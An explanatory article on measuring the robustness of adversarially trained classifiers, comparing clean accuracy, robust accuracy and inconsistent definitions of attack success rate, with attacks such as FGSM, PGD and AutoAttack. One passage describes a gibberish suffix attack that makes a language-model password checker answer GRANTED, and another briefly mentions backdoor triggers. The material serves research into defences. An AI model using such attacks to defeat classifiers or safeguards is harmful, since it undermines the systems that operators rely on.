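# Judging adversarially trained classifiers by attack success rate, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

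## What adversarial training does and why one number cannot judge it

Adversarial training is a way to make a classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam. In adversarial training, the developer alters some or all of those examples to push the current classifier towards a wrong answer, and trains it to give the right answer anyway. Evaluators usually judge the result by three numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of all test examples that the classifier gets right when they are unaltered. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right both unaltered and under every alteration the test's rules permit. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct examples that an attack turns into errors.

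### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. The term goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that well-chosen changes too small to see could alter a neural network's prediction on an image almost at will.

In the standard illustration, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, a change a person cannot see. For GoogLeNet, the image classifier they attacked, this corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The shift changed GoogLeNet's classification from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the labels in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

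Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change is enough by starting with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of *n* input values. Let *m* be the average size of a weight. An attacker who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the score by ε*mn*. For the same ε, the shift therefore grows with the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so changing each by 0.007 shifts the score by roughly 1,050 times the average weight. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

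An attacker cannot change a word by 0.007, so attacks on text usually add something instead. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into classifiers and tested them on several tasks, including a password check. In one example, the system password is "spinodal", the user types "distraught", and the right answer is DENIED. The instructions tell the classifier to ignore anything after the user's password. The attacker then appends a near-gibberish suffix of ten tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads text), beginning "answers doing critics". The passwords still differ, so a classifier that now answers GRANTED has made a mistake.

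Both cases depend on the alteration not changing the true label. The password task is constructed to guarantee this. For tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, Howe and colleagues checked a random sample for this by hand.

### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may do, and so determines which alterations count as fair attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one nobody could prove a claim of robustness wrong.

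An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. The maker of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights. A black-box attacker does not, and may have only a limited number of queries, the predicted probabilities, or just the predicted class. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

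The attacker may only make changes from a permitted set. For images, this set is usually defined by an ℓ∞ bound, which means no pixel may change by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a common test of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is normally 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 bound instead limits the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squares), so a few pixels may change a lot if the others stay the same. In the password task, the attacker may choose any ten tokens, in one fixed place.

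If the set of allowed changes is too large, the test is meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, which no classifier could label. The usual measure of robust error does not exclude such cases. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) states formally that this error is an upper bound on a classifier's vulnerability to changes that preserve the label.

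A classifier's robust accuracy against one permitted set of changes also may not hold against another. In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) built 45 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, such as dog against frog, and trained networks on each with TRADES, a well-known variant of adversarial training. With settings tuned to each problem, the networks averaged 73.36% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ bound used in training. They averaged 27.87% under an ℓ2 bound of 1.74, the length of a change that moves every pixel by 8/255. On pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, robust accuracy fell further, from 97.09% to 0.71%, but the ℓ2 bound there was 8.4. Mądry and colleagues thought that changes of length 4.5 on such digits could already confuse a person, so part of that fall may come from images that people would also misread.

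### The training objective and two attacks

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, the loss *L* being a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right answer. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker move first:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an example, *y* is its label, 𝒟 is the distribution that examples come from, and *S* is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ that produces the highest loss on a given example. The trainer then chooses weights that minimize the expected value of this worst-case loss, which is the outer minimum. In practice, a sum over the training examples replaces the expectation, as in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter,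 2020).

Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for networks of ordinary size, so the trainer runs an attack and treats what it finds as the maximum. The trainer then takes a normal training step on the altered input. By Danskin's theorem, this step lowers the worst-case loss for smooth functions. Mądry and colleagues concede that neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions and that their attack finds only approximate maxima. They defend the method on the grounds that the loss on attacked examples still fell steadily during training.

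The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives, for each pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM moves every pixel the full distance ε in that direction in a single step. This is the worst permitted change for a linear two-class model, but it may not be for a network whose loss curves within the permitted set.

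Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π returns the image to the permitted set, which for an ℓ∞ bound means clipping any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The attack usually starts at a random point in the set, and an evaluator can restart it from several such points and keep the worst outcome for the classifier. PGD-20 is PGD with twenty steps.

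An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD-20. Both attacks used the same ε, so the score was lower under PGD-20 only because its extra steps made the search for errors more effective. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that any accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may still find errors that this one missed.

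Attacks on text need a different kind of step. Howe and colleagues' main white-box attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the gradient to shortlist single-token replacements in the suffix, tries a batch of them, and carries the best into the next iteration. Their black-box baseline repeatedly draws ten random tokens until the classifier errs or the attack reaches its call limit.

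### Attacking every batch, or retraining in rounds

Developers use these attacks in training in two ways. The first generates attacks within a single training run. Mądry and colleagues replaced each small batch of training examples with its PGD-attacked version before updating the weights. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps, so every update required seven additional gradient computations. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier given clean and FGSM-attacked examples equal weight in the loss. Both teams computed each attack against the model's current weights and discarded the attacked examples after use.

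The second way is to retrain in rounds, as Howe and colleagues did. They began with a classifier that had already learned its task. In each round they attacked some training examples and added 200 attacked ones to a pool, which started empty. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, taking up to 800 from the pool and the rest from a set of 20,000 clean ones, and saved it. The first round used 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones, and from the fourth round on the mix was 800 attacked and 200 clean. When drawing from the pool, they favoured attacks that were recent or still caused a high loss. They also increased the number of GCG iterations from 8 towards 64 over the rounds, because an attack of fixed strength eventually almost stopped succeeding. The largest models went through 5 rounds and the smallest through 60.

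A pool keeps old attacks in the training data, including many aimed at earlier versions of the classifier. It also changes the unit of progress. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains language models this way, an "iteration" is one full cycle of building the pool and training on it, whereas in most training code it is one update of the weights. Curves from two projects may therefore not be comparable, even if their axes have the same label.

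Four more terms belong to both ways of working:

- A checkpoint is a copy of the classifier's weights saved at some point in training.
- A validation set is labelled data held out of training for making choices, such as which checkpoint to keep.
- A test set is separate labelled data that the evaluator leaves alone until those choices are final.
- A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches, or in an attack the random starting points.

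### Why one number fails

On a password test with 500 matching pairs and 500 that do not match, a classifier that always answers DENIED is right on 500 of the 1,000. No suffix can change its answer, so no attack can turn a correct answer into an error, and its attack success rate is 0. Judged by that number alone, this useless classifier is a perfect defence. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) gives a theoretical version of this example, in which a classifier that always outputs "positive" has the lowest possible robust error in a toy problem but a large error on ordinary data.

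Adversarial training can produce such classifiers by itself. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class, although ordinary training of the same networks gave accurate classifiers. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) reports a similar failure in detectors that separate real images from generated ones. Their PGD training stalled at a loss of about 0.69, which is ln 2, the loss of a two-class classifier that gives each class a probability of one half for every input.

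Clean accuracy alone has the opposite problem, because it can be high even when a classifier fails under attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained an ordinary network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network got 91.61% of clean test images right, but none of the 10,000 right under PGD-20 with three restarts. In *CÆNL* (2026), a project on choosing which images to label, clean accuracy improved, but the final checkpoints each got at most one of 5,000 images right under attack.

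The table compares Durgule's networks with a classifier that gives every image the same label, on the same test set, which has 1,000 images per class. Perturbations are at most ε = 0.1, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "coat" | 10.00% | 10.00% | 0% |
| Ordinary training | 91.61% | 0.00% | 100% |
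| Adversarial training at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 15.2% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 10.9% |

Attack success rate ranks the constant answer first, while clean accuracy favors the network that fails on every attacked image. Robust accuracy looks safe here only because there are ten classes, so a constant answer can score no more than 10%. With two classes of equal size, a constant answer scores 50%. On the CIFAR-10 pairs of Hagai and Weiss, ordinary networks averaged 86.02% clean and 32.49% robust accuracy, so robust accuracy alone would rank a constant answer well above them. Networks trained by TRADES with its recommended settings averaged 95.24% clean and 58.51% robust accuracy, which puts them less than nine points above a constant answer in robust accuracy.

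Robust accuracy also doesn't show how much clean accuracy was lost to adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues note that any such loss may be too much for a system that attackers rarely target and where a successful attack does little damage. Papers now generally report clean and robust accuracy side by side. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from a public leaderboard, all tested at 8/255, and found averages of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust classifier reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust. Bunzel objects that reporting only clean and robust accuracy leaves out what an ordinary classifier would have scored. On average, the robust classifiers' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

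## Computing the three numbers from one test set

Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate all come from the same three counts. The evaluator first runs the classifier on every unaltered test example and marks the ones it gets wrong. The evaluator then attacks each remaining example and records whether the attack finds a permitted change that causes an error. This puts every example into one of three groups:

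- *W* examples were wrong from the start.
- *B* examples were correct until the attack broke them.
- *S* examples were correct and survived the attack.

With *N* = *W* + *B* + *S* examples in total, clean accuracy *C*, robust accuracy *R* and attack success rate (ASR) are:

$$C=\frac{B+S}{N},\qquad R=\frac{S}{N},\qquad \mathrm{ASR}=\frac{B}{B+S}=\frac{C-R}{C}$$

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test examples right, and 600 of those stay right under attack. Then 100 examples were wrong before the attack (*W*), 300 became wrong under it (*B*) and 600 stayed right (*S*). Clean accuracy is 90%, robust accuracy is 60%, and attack success rate is 300/900, or 33.3%.

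### How the three numbers are tied together

Rearranging the last formula gives

$$R = C\,(1-\mathrm{ASR})$$

An example counts towards *R* only if the classifier gets it right both unaltered and under attack. The classifier gets a share *C* of all unaltered examples right, and a share 1 − ASR of those stay correct under attack, so *R* = *C* × (1 − ASR). Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) state the same identity in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They attack only the images that were classified correctly before the attack, which guarantees that the identity holds.

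*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) computes attack success rate by dividing the drop in accuracy by the accuracy before the attack, so two of the numbers determine the third. The paper's defence swaps random words for synonyms before the text reaches the classifier. On film reviews, the accuracy of one defended network fell from 86.5% to 79.3% under attack. On a set of questions sorted by topic, the accuracy of a network of the same design fell from 71.8% to 64.6%. Both lost 7.2 points, but attack success rate was 8.3% on the reviews and 10.0% on the questions, because accuracy before the attack was lower on the questions.

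The identity also gives the attack success rate when a source omits it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the AutoAttack test, lists clean and robust accuracy for many published classifiers. One CIFAR-10 classifier had 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% robust accuracy, so its attack success rate was 33.6%. Another had 87.03% and 49.25%, which gives 43.4%.

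Both accuracies must come from the same examples. Strong attacks are slow, so evaluators often run them on a sample of the test set. The AutoAttack evaluation used only 1,000 test points for one computationally demanding defence. The evaluator should then recompute clean accuracy on the sample, because the figure for the full test set may differ enough to distort the ratio.

### Splitting a change in robust accuracy

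When robust accuracy differs between two classifiers, the identity shows how much of the difference goes with clean accuracy and how much with attack success rate. Write σ for the survival rate, 1 − ASR, and number the classifiers 1 and 2. Then

$$R_2-R_1=\frac{\sigma_1+\sigma_2}{2}\,(C_2-C_1)+\frac{C_1+C_2}{2}\,(\sigma_2-\sigma_1)$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms that this equation is exact. For example, of Durgule's two adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks, the one trained at ε = 0.2 had 2.28 points more robust accuracy than the one trained at ε = 0.1. Its lower clean accuracy accounts for a loss of 1.38 points, and its higher survival rate for a gain of 3.66.

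Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, make a different split. They start from the clean accuracy *p* of a classifier with no defence and ask how far accuracy falls once there is both a defence and an attacker:

$$\delta=\gamma+(p-\gamma)\,\alpha$$

Here γ is the clean accuracy lost by adding the defence, α is the attack success rate against the defence, and the second term is the further accuracy lost to the attack. Since δ equals *p* − *R*, ranking several defences of one classifier by δ gives the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy. Splitting δ into two terms also shows how much of the loss comes from the defence and how much from the attack.

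Mahmood and colleagues also count a defence as an improvement only if its δ is below the undefended classifier's. Wang and Wang's results include a defence that fails this test. The accuracy of their undefended convolutional network for film reviews fell from 87.6% to 13.5% under a synonym attack called PWWS, so its δ was 74.1 points. When they trained the network on a mix of ordinary reviews and adversarial ones made in advance, it scored 86.3% on clean reviews and 10.5% under attack. The defence lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and the attack lowered it by another 75.8, giving a δ of 77.1 points, which is higher than with no defence.

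### What published papers count, and what they divide by

Papers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities. To compare them on the same counts, suppose the evaluator also attacks the 100 examples the classifier originally got wrong. Say 20 of them become correct, 30 move to a different wrong class, and 50 stay in the same wrong class.

The definition of attack success rate used so far divides by the number of initially correct examples. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on models that combine sound, video and text, counts "originally correct predictions that are flipped to incorrect". *SAIPAS* (2025), on classifiers of radar images, calls the same formula the "fooling rate" and notes that it was first called "error rate". *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024), on text classifiers, divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of texts minus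 the "skipped" ones, which the classifier already got wrong.

Other papers define the divisor less clearly. In *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), it is "all texts attempted", which could mean all 1,000 examples or only the 900. The results point to the 900. A language model classifying news had 94.5% clean accuracy, 19.1% accuracy under attack and a reported attack success rate of 79.6%. Dividing the drop in accuracy by the initially correct texts gives 79.8%, while dividing it by all texts gives 75.4%. The remaining 0.2-point difference would disappear if clean accuracy on the attacked texts was slightly under 94%. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) first defines the rate "on all test examples" and later, in describing the experiments, on the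 correctly classified ones.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calculates attack success rate by dividing "perturbed samples" by "all samples". This gives 30% here if only newly broken examples count. But the paper also describes the rate as robust accuracy from the attacker's point of view, which is true only if the 100 initial errors also count as successes, raising the rate to 40%.

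Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count every changed prediction, whether or not it was originally right. Here, 300 predictions changed from right to wrong, 20 from wrong to right and 30 from one wrong class to another, for a rate of 35%. They point out that this rate equals 1 − *R* when clean accuracy is 100%. They chose it because robust accuracy depends on a classifier's initial performance as well as on its robustness. As written, though, their formula also depends on initial performance, since changes among the initial errors add to the rate.

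A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the class the attacker chose. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calculates the success rate of untargeted attacks over the initially correct images, but that of targeted attacks over all images. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a test set of images with adversarial stickers, likewise reports the share of images given the attacker's label, along with clean and robust accuracy. Suppose each of the 1,000 examples has a target class, and that after the attack the classifier assigns this class to 120 of the 300 broken examples and 10 of the 100 initial errors. The table compares all the versions.

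| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broken, out of initially correct (*SoundBreak*, *SAIPAS*, Formento and colleagues) | 300/900 | 33.3% |
| Broken, out of all | 300/1,000 | 30.0% |
| Broken or wrong from the start, out of all (1 − *R*) | 400/1,000 | 40.0% |
| Wrong on the attacked input, out of all | 380/1,000 | 38.0% |
| Prediction changed, out of all (Djilani and colleagues) | 350/1,000 | 35.0% |
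| Target class reached, out of all (Dong and colleagues) | 130/1,000 | 13.0% |
| Target class reached, out of initially correct | 120/900 | 13.3% |

The untargeted success rate of the same attack on the same classifier ranges from 30% to 40%, depending on the definition. The gaps between these rates grow as clean accuracy falls. With perfect clean accuracy, the first five rows would be equal.

The same problem affects papers that report the defense's success rate instead of the attack's. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) reports "adversarial accuracy", defined as 100 − ASR, but does not give the divisor for ASR. If the divisor is the number of initially correct examples, as in the definition above, the classifier in the example has an adversarial accuracy of 66.7% but a robust accuracy of 60%. Mahmood and colleagues note that other papers call 100 − ASR "defense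 accuracy".

The difference can reverse a ranking when one classifier is weak. Gupta and colleagues tested defences on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Under the TextFooler attack, SampleShielder, which removes random parts of the text before classifying it, had an adversarial accuracy of 17.5%. Their own defence, ATINTER, which rewrites the text first, had 16.1%. But clean accuracy was only 41.4% with SampleShielder, against 83.0% with ATINTER. If ASR was calculated over initially correct texts, robust accuracy was about 7.2% for SampleShielder and 13.4% for ATINTER. Under another attack, SampleShielder's adversarial accuracy was 41.7%, slightly above its clean accuracy, which should not happen if the figure were robust accuracy. Gupta and colleagues noticed that SampleShielder's clean accuracy was close to random guessing, and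 preferred ATINTER for its balance of the two numbers.

Targeted rates need two more precautions. First, ordinary confusion between classes can look like success. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured this for backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data so that a trigger in the image later produces a chosen class. Even a model trained on clean labels classified 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of truck images with the trigger as deer. A raw success rate of 8% would therefore be much stronger evidence of a working backdoor for trucks than for dogs. Second, a targeted rate should not go into *R* = *C*(1 − ASR), because an image may end up in neither its true class nor the target class, and the classifier is then wrong even though the attack failed. Carlini and colleagues advise using both targeted and untargeted attacks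 and saying which one each result comes from.

Some defences can reject an input instead of classifying it. Mahmood and colleagues let the classifier return a "null" label for a suspicious input, and count the attack as a failure when it does. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* uses a second rate that counts only the successful attacks that a separate detector misses. If 40% of attacks succeed and the detector misses a quarter of those, this second rate is 10%. Neither measure can be compared with the attack success rate of a classifier that must always choose a class.

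The mean of the attack success rates for separate classes can differ from the rate over the whole test set. *SAIPAS* reports this mean as its main result. If an attack succeeds on 30 of 90 initially correct images in one class and all 10 in another, the mean of the two rates is 66.7%, but the rate over all 100 images is 40%. The identity with *C* and *R* holds for the rate over all the images but generally not for the mean.

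### Examples that were wrong from the start

Robust accuracy counts the *W* examples as failures, even though the attacker did nothing to them. The threat model permits a change of size zero, so an attacker can leave an input alone if the classifier already gets it wrong. For the same reason, *R* can never be higher than *C*.

An evaluator who attacks every example and reports accuracy on the results may get a number different from robust accuracy. Dong and colleagues define accuracy under attack this way, without requiring the clean prediction to be correct. In the example above, the 20 accidentally corrected examples count along with the 600 that stayed correct, so accuracy under attack is 62% and robust accuracy is 60%. Using 62% as *R* in (*C* − *R*)/*C* gives an attack success rate of 31.1%, although the attack broke the same number of correct examples.

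Such corrections are usually rare when the attack works by raising the loss on the true label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found an exception, which they called label leaking. Their image classifiers, trained on examples made with FGSM, the one-step attack, were much more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, which makes (*C* − *R*)/*C* negative. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is so simple and predictable that the classifier could apparently learn to recognize the label from the alteration.

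Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined an earlier adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed, because at most attack sizes the attack still caused more errors than it removed. The effect disappeared with multi-step attacks and with attacks that did not use the true label.

One of their remedies is to attack the class the classifier predicts instead of the true one. This stops the leak, but the attack can then correct mistakes in another way. If the classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog, an attack that pushes the image away from "dog" may push it back to "cat". The simplest safeguard is to leave the *W* examples out of the attack, which also saves computing time. If the evaluator attacks them anyway, they should stay in *W* regardless of the result.

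### The shrinking denominator

A serious drawback of dividing by the initially correct examples is that attack success rate can fall just because the classifier gets fewer clean examples right. The classifier in the earlier example gets 900 of 1,000 examples right, and 600 of those survive the attack. If it gets only 700 right after retraining and the same 600 survive, robust accuracy stays at 60%, but attack success rate falls from 33.3% to 14.3%, which looks like a large gain in robustness.

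Here is what happened to each group:

| Before retraining | Wrong after | Broken after | Surviving after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Correct, then broken | 200 | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| Correct and surviving | 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 600 | 1,000 |

The classifier now gets 200 fragile examples wrong without any attack. They used to count as successes for the attacker, but the attack success rate now excludes them. The formula for splitting a change in *R* gives a gain of 15.2 points from the higher survival rate and an equal loss from lower clean accuracy. The same 200 examples account for both. The split is therefore correct as arithmetic, but it does not show that retraining produced robustness and lowered clean accuracy as a separate side effect.

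Attack success rate can fall while robust accuracy gets worse. If retraining had left 650 examples correct before the attack and 570 after it, the rate would be 12.3% and robust accuracy 57%. In general, the rate falls whenever clean accuracy shrinks by a larger proportion than robust accuracy. Anyone who tracks the rate over rounds of retraining, as in the study by Howe and colleagues, therefore also needs clean accuracy for every round.

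Formento and colleagues' results show a mild form of the problem in real classifiers. They trained the language model BERT to judge film reviews in several ways and attacked it by replacing words. Four of the results were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.0% | 32.6% | 62.09% |
| A2T | 86.8% | 32.6% | 62.44% |
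| DSRM | 87.6% | 32.6% | 62.79% |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2% | 32.4% | 61.52% |

The first three are equally accurate under attack, so their attack success rates differ only because their clean accuracies do. DSRM has the best clean accuracy and therefore the worst attack success rate. FreeLB++ has the best attack success rate but the lowest clean and robust accuracy. These gaps are small. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test set of 500 reviews. If so, FreeLB++ classifies one fewer review correctly under attack than the others.

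The effect may be larger for defences that can reject an image instead of classifying it. Mahmood and colleagues report attack success rates below 11% for their null-label defence, which lowers clean accuracy by 11 to 18 percentage points. An unaltered image that receives the null label is not correctly classified, so it is excluded from the denominator of the attack success rate. Images near the border between two classes are probably both the most likely to be rejected and the easiest to attack. The success rate may therefore be low partly because the defence rejects these images before they are attacked. Mahmood and colleagues' δ does count these rejected images.

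### Why the conditional rate is still useful

Dividing by the number of initially correct examples is still useful. Meng and colleagues do so to keep clean accuracy "from confounding the results", and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do so to separate the effect of the attack from errors the classifier makes anyway. For example, two classifiers could both have 57% robust accuracy, one with 95% clean accuracy and the other with 60%. Their attack success rates would be 40% and 5%. The first classifier is accurate on ordinary inputs but fragile under attack, while the second makes many errors on ordinary inputs but the attack rarely changes its correct predictions. Their developers have different problems to solve, which they could not see from robust accuracy alone.

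The choice of denominator hardly matters when comparing attacks. If several untargeted attacks run against one fixed classifier on the same examples, *C* is the same for all of them, so the attack with the highest conditional rate also leaves the lowest robust accuracy. This is the case in much of the work where the conditional definition is standard, including *SoundBreak* and *SAIPAS*, which study attacks. The denominator matters when comparing classifiers, because each conditional rate counts only the examples that classifier got right before the attack. These sets can differ, and a less accurate classifier may be left with mostly easy examples.

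The easiest remedy is to publish the counts *W*, *B* and *S*, or at least *N*, *C* and *R*. A reader can then compute attack success rate over either the initially correct examples or the whole test set. Attack success rate alone isn't enough to convert between the two. If the rate is over the initially correct examples, a reader who also has robust accuracy can recover clean accuracy as *R*/(1 − ASR), unless the attack succeeded on all of them.

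Listing the outcome for each example is better still, because it allows a table like the one above, showing how examples move between groups. Two classifiers can have identical totals but withstand attacks on quite different examples. Carlini and colleagues also recommend scoring per example when there are several attacks, counting an example as broken if any attack breaks it.

With such a list, the evaluator can also compare two classifiers on only the examples that both get right. In the retraining case there are 700 of these. The attack broke 100 of them before retraining and 100 afterwards, so the success rate is 14.3% both times and the apparent improvement disappears. This comparison still has to appear next to clean accuracy, because the shared set leaves out the 200 examples that the classifier got right only before retraining. The shared set also becomes less representative as more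 classifiers are added, because it excludes every example that any of them gets wrong, and the remaining examples are increasingly the easy ones.

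## Choosing the attack and stating its budget

The counts *B* and *S* depend on both the classifier and the attack. A better attack would move some examples from *S* to *B*, which is why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Clean accuracy does not depend on the attack, so the measured attack success rate is a lower bound on what a perfect attacker would achieve.

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving, for individual examples, that no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer. The lower bound is the share of test examples that are both correctly classified and certified. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* and tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits whose developers had proved a robust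 accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value is within a range of 0.64 points. Clean accuracy was 98.38%, which puts a perfect attacker's success rate between 4.5% and 5.1%. The developers' own attacks had lowered measured robust accuracy only to 96.38%, leaving a range of 3.06 points.

Such narrow bands are rare. Carlini and colleagues note that certification usually requires a network designed for it, and that in 2019 the best uncertified defences had far higher estimated robustness than the certified ones. A certificate also covers only the examples it was computed for, and it can be wrong if the software has a bug. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs. Most adversarially trained classifiers have only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and how tight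 it is depends on the attack.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with a step size of 2ε and adjusts it automatically. At set checkpoints, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and Croce and Hein found that its loss usually levels off after a few steps, however many steps are allowed.

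The first APGD attack raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. This loss has a weakness. Let *z* be the raw class scores and *p* the probabilities computed from them. For an example with label *y*, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the classifier gives the right class a probability very close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the scores by a large constant, which doesn't change any predictions.

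The second APGD attack therefore uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a target class *t*, with *z*₍₁₎ the highest score, *z*₍₃₎ the third highest and so on, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

This ratio stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant or have a constant added to them. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. The formula needs at least four classes, so testing a two-class classifier requires a different loss.

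The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients, but searches for the smallest change that reaches a target class instead of the highest loss within ε. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, based only on the classifier's scores, for up to 5,000 queries. Each run of the three gradient attacks takes 100 steps.

An example counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it, so the evaluator only has to run each attack on the examples that survived the previous ones. The table gives robust accuracy for five of the classifiers Croce and Hein tested, all under ℓ∞ bounds, with ε about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST.

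| Classifier | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, vanishing gradients | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| CIFAR-10, highest clean accuracy of these four | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
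| MNIST, certified | 98.38% | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% |

For the ordinary adversarially trained network in the first row, the choice among the gradient attacks makes little difference. In the fourth row, an evaluator who used only cross-entropy would have reported 89.48% robust accuracy for a classifier with no robustness. In the third row, FAB had no successful attacks and Square Attack did best. APGD with DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same classifier, the smallest worst-case gap of the four attacks. The largest gap for cross-entropy was 89 points.

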